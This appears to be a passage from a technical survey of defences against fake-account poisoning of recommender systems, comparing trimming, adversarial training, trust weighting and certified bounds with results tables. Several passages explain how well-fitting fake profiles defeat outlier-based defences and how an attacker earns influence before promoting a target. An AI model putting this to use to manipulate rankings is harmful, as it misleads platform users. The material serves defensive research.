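Ordinary matrix factorisation squares each error, so ratings that the model predicts badly have the most influence on training. If the model predicts 2 stars and a fake account gives 5, the error of 3 moves the item's factors three times as far as an error of 1 would. An M-estimator replaces the square with a function that grows more slowly. A common choice is the Huber loss:

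$$\rho(e) = \begin{cases} \tfrac12 e^2 & \text{if } |e| \le \delta \\ \delta\left(|e| - \tfrac12\delta\right) & \text{if } |e| > \delta \end{cases}$$

With $\delta$ set to 1, an error of 3 moves the factors no further than an error of 1. This limits the effect of each rating but not the number of fake ratings.

Mehta, Hofmann and Nejdl applied M-estimators to collaborative filtering in 2007. In 2010, Cheng and Hurley instead ignored the ratings with the largest errors. *Recommending under Threat of Manipulation* (2013) reports that this gave more protection, and tested a variant of it on MovieLens 1M. In each round of training, the recommender kept only the best-fitting share of each user's and each film's ratings. The attacker used average-attack profiles to promote four films, one at a time. The table shows the prediction shift in stars.

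| Fake accounts, as a share of users | All ratings kept | 80% kept | 60% kept | 50% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| 2% | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| 4% | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| 6% | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| 10% | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.72–0.73 | 0.74–0.75 |

Accuracy barely changed with the size of the attack, but it fell steadily as the recommender trimmed more ratings. Light trimming reduced the effect of the largest attacks by about a third but did nothing against the smallest. Heavy trimming helped against the smallest attacks but not the largest, and some intermediate combinations of trimming and attack size gave slightly worse results than no defence. The test had only four target films, so differences of a few hundredths could be due to chance.

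Trimming can backfire because the recommender measures errors against a model that has already learned from the fakes. Suppose an obscure film has ten honest two-star ratings and 50 fake five-star ones. A model that predicts the average, 4.5, is wrong by 2.5 stars on the honest ratings and by 0.5 on the fakes. Dropping the worst-fitting 20%, or 12 ratings, removes all ten honest ones and raises the prediction to 5. The largest attack in the table used about 600 fake accounts, and the average film in the data has only about 250 ratings.

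No single setting was best against every attack, so the paper treats the choice as a game between platform and attacker. If the platform cares mainly about accuracy but also somewhat about preventing manipulation, its safest strategy is to choose at random between light trimming and no trimming.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training prepares a model for worse conditions than those in its training data. The established version for recommenders, adversarial personalised ranking (APR), disturbs the model's parameters $\Theta$ during training:

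$$\min_\Theta\ L(\Theta) + \lambda \max_{\|\Delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\Theta + \Delta)$$

The first term is the ordinary training error. The second is the error after the most harmful small change, $\Delta$, to the user and item factors. The model therefore learns factors that still work after slight shifts. Xie and colleagues' attack, SharpAP, uses the same technique to make fake profiles work on unfamiliar recommenders.

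Wu, Lian and colleagues (2021), in *Fight Fire with Fire*, object that real attackers add accounts rather than altering parameters directly. Their method, adversarial poisoning training, adds simulated fake users to the training data to counteract an attacker's accounts. It estimates how each possible fake user would affect the model's total error and adds those that would reduce it most. In tests with five attacks on four data sets, the method resisted poisoning better than earlier defences, and in most cases it also improved accuracy on new data. Wu and colleagues prove that it can raise an upper bound on robustness, but this does not guarantee that a particular system becomes more robust.

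Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the Shortest Plank*, return to disturbing the parameters. They found that attacks usually affect only a few users, who tend to be those whose behaviour the model fits best. Their method, vulnerability-aware adversarial training (VAT), applies larger disturbances to those users and smaller ones to the rest.

The table shows results for matrix factorisation on Gowalla, a site where 29,858 users recorded the places they visited. Fake accounts, equal in number to 1% of users, promoted five unpopular places. The ordinary hit ratio measures how well the top 20 recommendations matched places users went to.

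| Defence | Ordinary hit ratio, no attack | Ordinary hit ratio, RevAdv attack | Target in top 50, bandwagon attack | Target in top 50, RevAdv attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.4% | 10.7% | 0.12% | 0.25% |
| Removing unlikely interactions | 10.5% | 10.6% | 0.17% | 0.36% |
| GraphRfi (trust weighting) | 10.4% | 10.5% | 0.15% | 0.21% |
| APR | 13.1% | 13.1% | 0.18% | 0.26% |
| VAT | 13.4% | 13.5% | 0.10% | 0.10% |

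VAT reduced the number of people who saw a given target under the RevAdv attack from about 73 to about 31. Both forms of adversarial training also made the recommender more accurate when there was no attack, probably because they stopped it from fitting chance patterns in sparse data. Trimming, by contrast, always reduced accuracy when it gave protection. APR alone gave no clear protection here, though it did better on some other combinations of recommender and data.

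Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Recommender System via Cooperative Training*, point out that the strength of the disturbance is hard to set. They instead train three recommenders side by side. When two of them predict the same rating for an item a user hasn't rated, the third uses that prediction as extra training data. The method deletes nothing, and the additional ratings dilute the false ones. But all three models learn from the same poisoned data, so they could agree on a false prediction.

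The same paper shows why published results may overstate how well defences work. Most attacks in these tests are designed for undefended recommenders. When the researchers designed an attack against their own defence, improving the two in turn, the attack did more harm than the version designed without the defence. Comparisons between papers are also unreliable because researchers prepare data and set attack budgets differently, a problem Wang, Ye and colleagues (2023) raise in *RecAD*. The more recent *Robust Recommendation Adversarial Training Based on Self-Purification Data Sanitization*, by Long, Chen and Chen, starts from VAT and combines adversarial training with data cleaning.

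### Weighting accounts by trust

Instead of deleting a suspicious account, a platform can multiply the account's errors in training by a trust weight, $t_u$, between 0 and 1:

$$\sum_u t_u \sum_i (r_{ui} - \hat r_{ui})^2$$

If a detector gives 100 fake accounts an average weight of 0.2, they influence the model about as much as 20 ordinary accounts. A real customer whom the detector wrongly flags keeps some influence, whereas removing the account would leave none.

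GraphRfi, which combines recommendation and fraud detection in one model, works on this principle. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, its detector learned from simulated random attacks. With the graph-based recommender LightGCN on Gowalla, GraphRfi reduced the share of users who saw a target item after a random attack from 0.23% to 0.10%. After a bandwagon attack, the share was higher with GraphRfi (0.71%) than without it (0.64%).

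Lai, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Recommendation from Adaptive Fraudster Detection*, attribute this weakness to the labels. GraphRfi needs examples of accounts known to be genuine or fake, but on a real platform some fakes will be labelled genuine. The detector then learns to classify similar accounts as genuine. Lai and colleagues' version allows for uncertainty in the labels.

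A platform without labels can base trust on agreement with other users, as the Community Notes filter does, but a large enough group of attackers can then earn trust by agreeing with one another. Basing trust on evidence from outside the ratings, such as a verified purchase, avoids this problem but does not identify paid reviewers who bought the product.

### False ratings that fit and honest ratings that don't

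Trimming, M-estimators and the removal of unlikely interactions all treat a large error as a sign that a rating may be false, but a well-designed fake profile produces small errors. In an average attack, the filler ratings are close to what the model would predict, and once enough accounts give the target the same rating, the model learns to predict that rating too.

The table shows how much this matters in Zhang and colleagues' tests of LightGCN on Yelp reviews. It gives the share of users with a target item in their top 50 recommendations. The denoising method discards user-item interactions that the model scores as a poor match.

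| Attack | No defence | Denoising | VAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.38% | 0.06% | 0.08% |
| Bandwagon | 1.29% | 1.61% | 0.69% |
| Optimised against a deep-learning recommender | 0.45% | 3.94% | 0.37% |
| RevAdv | 1.76% | 5.97% | 0.93% |

Denoising worked very well against random profiles, which match nobody's tastes, but it made the target of the two optimised attacks three to nine times as visible. This is probably because it kept the fake interactions, which the attacker had designed to look plausible, and discarded real ones that would have counteracted them.

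Methods that cap every account's influence do not depend on spotting outliers, so a fake profile gains no extra influence by fitting the rest of the data well. The modified median, for example, treats every vote the same way, however plausible it is. Matrix factorisation has no equally simple cap, because one account affects an item's factors both through its rating and through its own factors.

Trimming can remove honest ratings from people with unusual tastes. Suppose 40 people give a film two stars and four fans of an obscure genre give it five. A model with no factor for that genre predicts about 2.3 for everyone, so its errors are by far the largest on the fans' ratings, and a recommender that trims the 10% of the film's ratings with the largest errors drops all four. Trimming does most harm to the smallest minorities, because if the genre had enough fans for the model to learn a factor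 for it, the errors on their ratings would shrink and the ratings would survive.

Agreement-based ranking excludes minority tastes by design. This is reasonable for notes about whether a post is misleading, but it would rule out a film that only horror fans enjoy. A recommender can still suggest the film to horror fans because it also uses the match between user and item factors, which Community Notes leaves out of a note's score.

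This harm would barely change the usual measures of accuracy. If a defence halved the hit ratio for the 2% of users with the rarest tastes, VAT's ordinary hit ratio on Gowalla would fall only from 13.4% to about 13.3%. An overall figure also cannot show whose recommendations got worse, so researchers would have to report accuracy separately for users with rare tastes.

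## Provable limits on an attacker's influence

A defence's success against one attack is weak evidence that it will stop the next, as Zhang and colleagues' denoising results illustrate. A certified guarantee avoids this problem because it is a proof that no attack within a stated budget can change a system's output by more than a stated amount. The main results for recommenders limit different kinds of harm and rely on different assumptions.

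### Learning which data to trust

In *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems*, Van Roy and Yan (2009) prove a limit for a class of methods they call linear. A linear algorithm estimates how likely every possible complete set of ratings $x$ is. If it trains on honest and fake accounts together, its estimate is a weighted average of what it would learn from each group alone:

$$P(x) = (1-r)\,P_{\text{honest}}(x) + r\,P_{\text{fake}}(x)$$

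where $r$ is the share of accounts that are fake. To predict a user's next rating, the algorithm gives more weight to whichever group's data better predicted that user's earlier ratings.

Fake data that predict badly soon lose their influence. Suppose 10% of accounts are fake. The honest data imply that a user has an 80% chance of liking each of several films, and the fake data imply a 20% chance. The first prediction is 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74%. If the user likes the first film, the weight on the fake data falls from 10% to 2.7%, and the next prediction is 78.4%. If the user also likes the second film, the weight falls to 0.7% and the prediction rises to 79.6%.

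The proof starts from the fact that $P_{\text{fake}}(x)$ cannot be negative. $P(x)$ is therefore at least $(1-r)P_{\text{honest}}(x)$, and the ratio $P_{\text{honest}}(x)/P(x)$ is at most $1/(1-r)$, whatever ratings the attacker chooses. Van Roy and Yan measure distortion by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average logarithm of this ratio. The divergence for a whole set of ratings equals the sum of the divergences for the successive predictions, so that sum is at most $\ln(1/(1-r))$. Averaged over the $n$ products a user has rated,

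$$\text{distortion} \le \frac{1}{n}\ln\frac{1}{1-r}$$

The total is fixed, so the average shrinks as the user rates more products.

On a scale from 0 to 1, the root-mean-square change in predicted ratings is at most the square root of half the distortion. With $r$ = 10% and $n$ = 21, the distortion is at most 0.105/21 = 0.0050, so the change is at most √0.0025, or about 0.05. Van Roy and Yan conclude that if a system is 80% accurate at predicting whether users will like a product, manipulation cannot reduce its accuracy below 75% once users have rated 21 products.

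The last step of this argument seems to overstate the guaranteed accuracy. Suppose 55% of honest users like a product, so the system predicts "like" and is right 55% of the time. If 10% of accounts are fakes that dislike it, the estimated probability falls to 49.5%, so the system predicts "dislike" and is right only 45% of the time. Accuracy has fallen by 10 points, although the probability fell by only 5.5. In general, accuracy can fall by up to twice the change in probability. The argument therefore guarantees 70% accuracy after 21 ratings, and it takes 85 ratings to guarantee 75%. The 75% figure may still be correct for 21 ratings, but it would need a different proof.

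The guarantee also covers only the average over many products, and Van Roy and Yan say that it does not protect any particular one. An attacker can copy honest tastes on every product except the target, so a user's history never helps distinguish the fake accounts from honest ones. If the fakes make up 10% of accounts and 30% of honest users like the target, the predicted probability that a user likes it rises to 37% and stays there. The bound allows a change of up to 0.23 on one product, almost a full star on a five-star scale.

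Finally, the proof assumes that the user's tastes follow the patterns in the honest data. Someone with tastes unlike those of earlier honest users might agree with the fake accounts by chance, and the system would then give the fake data more weight.

### Why nearest neighbours escape the bound

A nearest-neighbour method does not weigh honest data against fake data in this way. The accounts that caused a wrong prediction may remain among the user's neighbours.

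Van Roy and Yan construct an example in which all honest users agree about every product, but each leaves some unrated. Half of all accounts are fake. Each fake account copies one honest account's ratings and gives wrong ratings to the products that account left unrated, so a new user's ratings match the fake accounts as closely as the honest ones.

For every second product, the nearest neighbours then split equally into honest accounts, fake accounts that copied the correct rating, and fake accounts that filled in a missing rating with the wrong value. The method therefore predicts 2/3 when the correct rating is 1. Its root-mean-square error stays at 0.24 however many products the user has rated. By contrast, for a linear method with half of its accounts fake, the bound on the error falls below 0.24 after seven ratings and to 0.09 after 40.

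They also tested three methods on Netflix ratings, with 4,000 honest users and 500 films. Fake accounts made up 10%, 30% or 50% of the total and gave the highest rating to half of the films. Distortion stayed below the bound for a linear method and for a second method that becomes linear as the data grow. It was far above the bound for a nearest-neighbour method that used ten neighbours. However, promoting half of the films gives a robust method many errors to learn from, so the test is weak evidence about an attack on a single film. The robust methods were reasonably accurate, but less so than Netflix's own system at the time.

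### Influence that accounts must earn

The bound for linear methods depends on the share of accounts that are fake. The bound for the Influence Limiter (Resnick and Sami, 2007) depends instead on the number of fake accounts and assumes nothing about how many honest raters there are.

The algorithm processes ratings in the order they arrive. When an account rates an item, the algorithm records how this changes the prediction for a particular user. If that user later rates the item, the account gains influence for having made the prediction more accurate or loses influence for having made it less accurate.

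A new account starts with a small allowance of $c/n$, where $n$ is the number of fake accounts the system must withstand and $c$ is the maximum total damage allowed. The algorithm scales down each change an account makes so that the change can do no more harm than the account's allowance plus its net contribution so far. Each account can therefore do at most $c/n$ of net damage, and $n$ accounts can do at most $c$ in total.

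In *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (2008), Resnick and Sami define a recommender as $(n, c)$-robust if an attacker with at most $n$ fake identities cannot cause more than $c$ of immediate damage, summed over all items. Damage here means an increase in prediction error, for example from raising the prediction for a bad item.

For example, suppose $c$ is 1 and $n$ is 100, so each account starts with an allowance of 0.01. The system measures squared error and predicts a 50% chance that the user will like a film. A new account's rating would move this to 90%, but the limiter caps it at about 51%. If the user likes the film, the error falls from 0.25 to 0.24, and the account's allowance nearly doubles to 0.02. If the same thing happens with each new film, the account has full influence by the eighth film.

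An attacker gains little influence by copying earlier raters, because the prediction already reflects their opinions. The attacker has to contribute something new to gain influence, but can then use it on the target. After seven useful ratings, the account in the example could raise the prediction from 50% to 90% for a film that the user will dislike. The user is still no more than 0.01 worse off overall than if the account had never existed, since the earlier ratings helped. The attacker may be satisfied with this result, because the aim was to promote one film.

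The guarantee has a further weakness, which Resnick and Sami acknowledge. It counts only the immediate change in a prediction, but a rating can also alter how the recommender interprets later ratings. A fake account might make two items look similar without affecting any current prediction much. When an honest user then rates one of them, the prediction for the other could move the wrong way, and the honest user would lose influence. A second fake account could then gain influence by correcting the mistake. Traders in prediction markets can also mislead one another for profit, but this is difficult. Resnick and Sami consider such attacks a greater threat to recommenders, because the algorithms are well known and an attacker can work out the effects in advance.

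### The cost of distrust

Limiting the influence of new accounts wastes information from honest ones. In the example, the system makes little use of an honest newcomer's first few ratings. The allowance roughly doubles with each useful rating, so the delay grows with the logarithm of $n/c$. Preparing for 10,000 fake accounts instead of 100 lowers the starting allowance to 0.0001 and adds only about seven ratings to the delay.

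Resnick and Sami prove that the Influence Limiter discards, in total, information of order at most $\log(n/c)$ from each honest rater. *The information cost of manipulation-resistance in recommender systems* (Resnick and Sami, 2008) proves that any $(n, c)$-robust recommender must, in the worst case, discard information of order at least $\log(n/c)$ from each honest rater. A better algorithm could therefore reduce the loss only by a constant factor.

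The lower bound comes from an attack in which fake accounts rate at random. If 1,024 accounts guess whether a user will like each film, with an even chance of being right, on average one of them will be right ten times in a row. With about a million accounts, one will be right 20 times in a row. A system that trusted every account after ten correct ratings would trust some of these guessers, so it has to require more correct ratings as the number of possible fakes grows.

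If the number of fake accounts is unlimited, so is the wait. A recommender that is robust against such an attack must therefore discard all information from genuine raters, which makes it useless.

The bound for linear methods has a similar form. Suppose a site has 10,000 honest users and 10,000 fake accounts. The bound guarantees that the average change in predictions stays below 0.05 once users have rated 139 products. With a million fake accounts, users would need to rate more than 900.

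Paul Christiano's *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (2016) describes a protocol for communities whose members must decide whether to deal with one another. It lets honest users interact reliably while limiting the damage from each malicious or incompetent user. The worst-case loss per user does not depend on the number of users, and it grows more slowly than the average number of interactions per user. If the loss grew with the square root of that average, for instance, 100 times as many interactions would cause only ten times the loss.

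The protocol's guarantee holds for every group of honest users at the same time, so groups with incompatible tastes can coexist, whereas Community Notes requires such groups to agree. The protocol limits the damage each malicious user can do, but total damage can still grow as an attacker adds accounts.

### Voting among many recommenders

*PORE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) draws many small random samples of users, trains a separate recommender on each and combines their recommendations by vote. If only a few accounts are fake, a sample will often contain none of them. The method works with any recommendation algorithm and assumes that the attacker knows everything about the system and can give any ratings to any number of items.

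The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw a random sample of $s$ users from the $n$ users on the site.
2. Train a recommender on the sample, and let it vote for one item for each user in the sample.
3. Repeat this many times (100,000 in the main experiments).
4. Recommend to each user the ten items with the most votes.

The certificate states how many of a chosen set of items, such as films the user is known to like, will remain in the user's top ten whatever $e$ fake accounts do. The proof assumes the worst, which is that the attacker controls every vote from a sample with at least one fake account. For each vote that a user receives from a clean sample, the number of votes from contaminated samples is

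$$a = \frac{\binom{n+e-1}{s-1}}{\binom{n-1}{s-1}} - 1$$

The first binomial coefficient counts all the possible samples that include the user after the attack, and the second counts the clean ones.

Suppose a film has a share $v$ of the clean votes, and its ten strongest rivals have a combined share $w$. To push the film out of the top ten, the attacker must bring all ten rivals up to at least $v$, which takes at least $10v - w$ extra votes. The film is therefore safe as long as

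$$a < 10v - w$$

This is a simplified form of Jia and colleagues' condition, which also allows for uncertainty about the vote shares. PORE cannot train a recommender on every possible sample, so it estimates the shares from 100,000 trained recommenders. The probability that errors in these estimates make the certificate wrong for even one user is at most 0.1%.

The table shows $a$ for the sample sizes in the main experiments, calculated from the formula.

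| Fake accounts | MovieLens 100K (943 users, samples of 200) | MovieLens 1M (6,040 users, samples of 500) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 9.6 | 1.4 |
| 28 | about 690 | 10.1 |

If a film has 20% of the clean votes and its ten strongest rivals have 5% each, it is safe while $a$ is below 1.5, so it can withstand three fake accounts on MovieLens 100K and ten on MovieLens 1M. Even a film with all the clean votes loses its guarantee once $a$ reaches 10. With these settings, PORE therefore guarantees nothing for any user once there are 11 fake accounts on MovieLens 100K (about 1.2% of users) or 28 on MovieLens 1M (about 0.5%). Recommendations might still survive larger attacks in practice.

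An earlier certificate, designed for classifiers, is calculated for each rival item separately, as if the attacker could give every contaminated vote to all of them at once. When Jia and colleagues adapted it to recommenders and tested it on MovieLens 10M, it guaranteed nothing against even one fake account. PORE gives stronger guarantees because it accounts for the attacker having to divide the votes among several items.

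### What voting costs

PORE has little effect on accuracy when there is no attack. The table shows the share of top-ten recommendations that matched films in users' held-out ratings. The recommenders used either item-item filtering or BPR, a form of matrix factorisation.

| | One item-item recommender | Item-item with voting | One BPR recommender | BPR with voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 100K | 33.1% | 33.3% | 35.0% | 35.2% |
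| MovieLens 1M | 27.0% | 26.3% | 32.4% | 36.3% |

Jia and colleagues used larger samples of 300 and 1,000 users for this comparison. At those sizes, the guarantee would disappear at seven fake accounts on the smaller data set and 14 on the larger. They report similar accuracy with smaller samples, so the comparison is probably still fair. But a platform can't keep shrinking the samples, because each recommender would eventually have too little data to learn from.

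The main drawback is the amount of computation. Training 100,000 recommenders on 200 users each means processing 20 million profiles, about 21,000 times as many as training a single recommender on all 943 users. The recommenders can train in parallel, and far fewer are enough for good recommendations when there is no attack. The large number is needed mainly to estimate the vote shares precisely enough for a strong certificate. For MovieLens 10M, Jia and colleagues trained only 1,000 recommenders, each on 5,000 users.

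Calculating the certificate also requires clean data. A researcher can assume that MovieLens contains no fake accounts, but the operator of a live site does not know which of its accounts are fake. The operator could calculate the certificate from trusted users alone, if it has a representative group of them.

### A single target item

PORE's certificate covers untargeted attacks, which aim to make recommendations worse in general. If it guarantees that nine of a user's ten recommendations will remain, the attacker's item could still take the remaining slot. This could happen for every user, so a promotion attack might reach a hit ratio of 100% without violating the guarantee.

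To guarantee that a target item stays out of a user's top ten recommendations, PORE would have to guarantee all ten places, and even the item in tenth place would need more votes than the attacker could give the target. On MovieLens 100K, one fake account controls 0.27 votes for every clean vote, so each of the ten items would need more than 27% of the clean votes. That is impossible when each recommender has one vote per user, because the ten shares would add up to more than 100%. Letting each recommender vote for several items makes such a guarantee possible against very small attacks, but weakens the certificate against larger ones. Jia and colleagues leave to future work a limit on how many users see a target item.

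The other two guarantees have the same gap for different reasons:

| | Linear filtering | Influence Limiter | PORE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on the attacker | Share of accounts | Number of accounts | Number of accounts |
| What the proof limits | Average distortion over the products a user has rated | Total immediate damage, after subtracting any help | Loss of good items from a user's list |
| Main cost | Users must rate many products first | Honest newcomers have little influence | Training thousands of recommenders |
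| How one item can still gain | The distortion falls mostly on that item | The attacker first earns influence on other items | The item takes a place the certificate does not protect |

*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) offers certificates against attackers who adapt their false data while a model is learning, which is relevant to recommenders that update continuously. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) extends certificates to text generation. In one test, it certifies an AI agent's choice of software tools when 0.5% of the training data is poisoned. Neither paper provides the missing guarantee for a single target item in a recommender.

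### What identity checks would add

All these guarantees depend on a limit on the number or share of fake accounts, but none enforces that limit. A platform could enforce it by checking identities, for example by asking for a credit card number. Van Roy and Yan think this may work in some settings, but they warn that on sites without payments, such as YouTube, it would intrude on privacy and drive users away.

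Where checks are practical, they let a system stay robust with fewer ratings from each honest user. If they cut the number of fake accounts an attacker could open from a million to 1,000, the Influence Limiter could give each newcomer 1,000 times the starting allowance, and an honest newcomer in the earlier example would reach full influence about ten ratings sooner. On the site with 10,000 honest users, cutting the number of fakes from 10,000 to 1,000 would lower the number of products each user has to rate from 139 to 20.

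Identity checks do not stop an attacker from hiring real people, who would pass them. At the prices De Toni and colleagues cite for real users, the 28 accounts that cancel PORE's guarantee on MovieLens 1M would cost less than a dollar. Rating enough films to influence a recommender is more work, however, and would probably cost more. Van Roy and Yan also consider using only purchase data, which they expect to come mostly from honest users, but that data would also include the purchases of paid reviewers.
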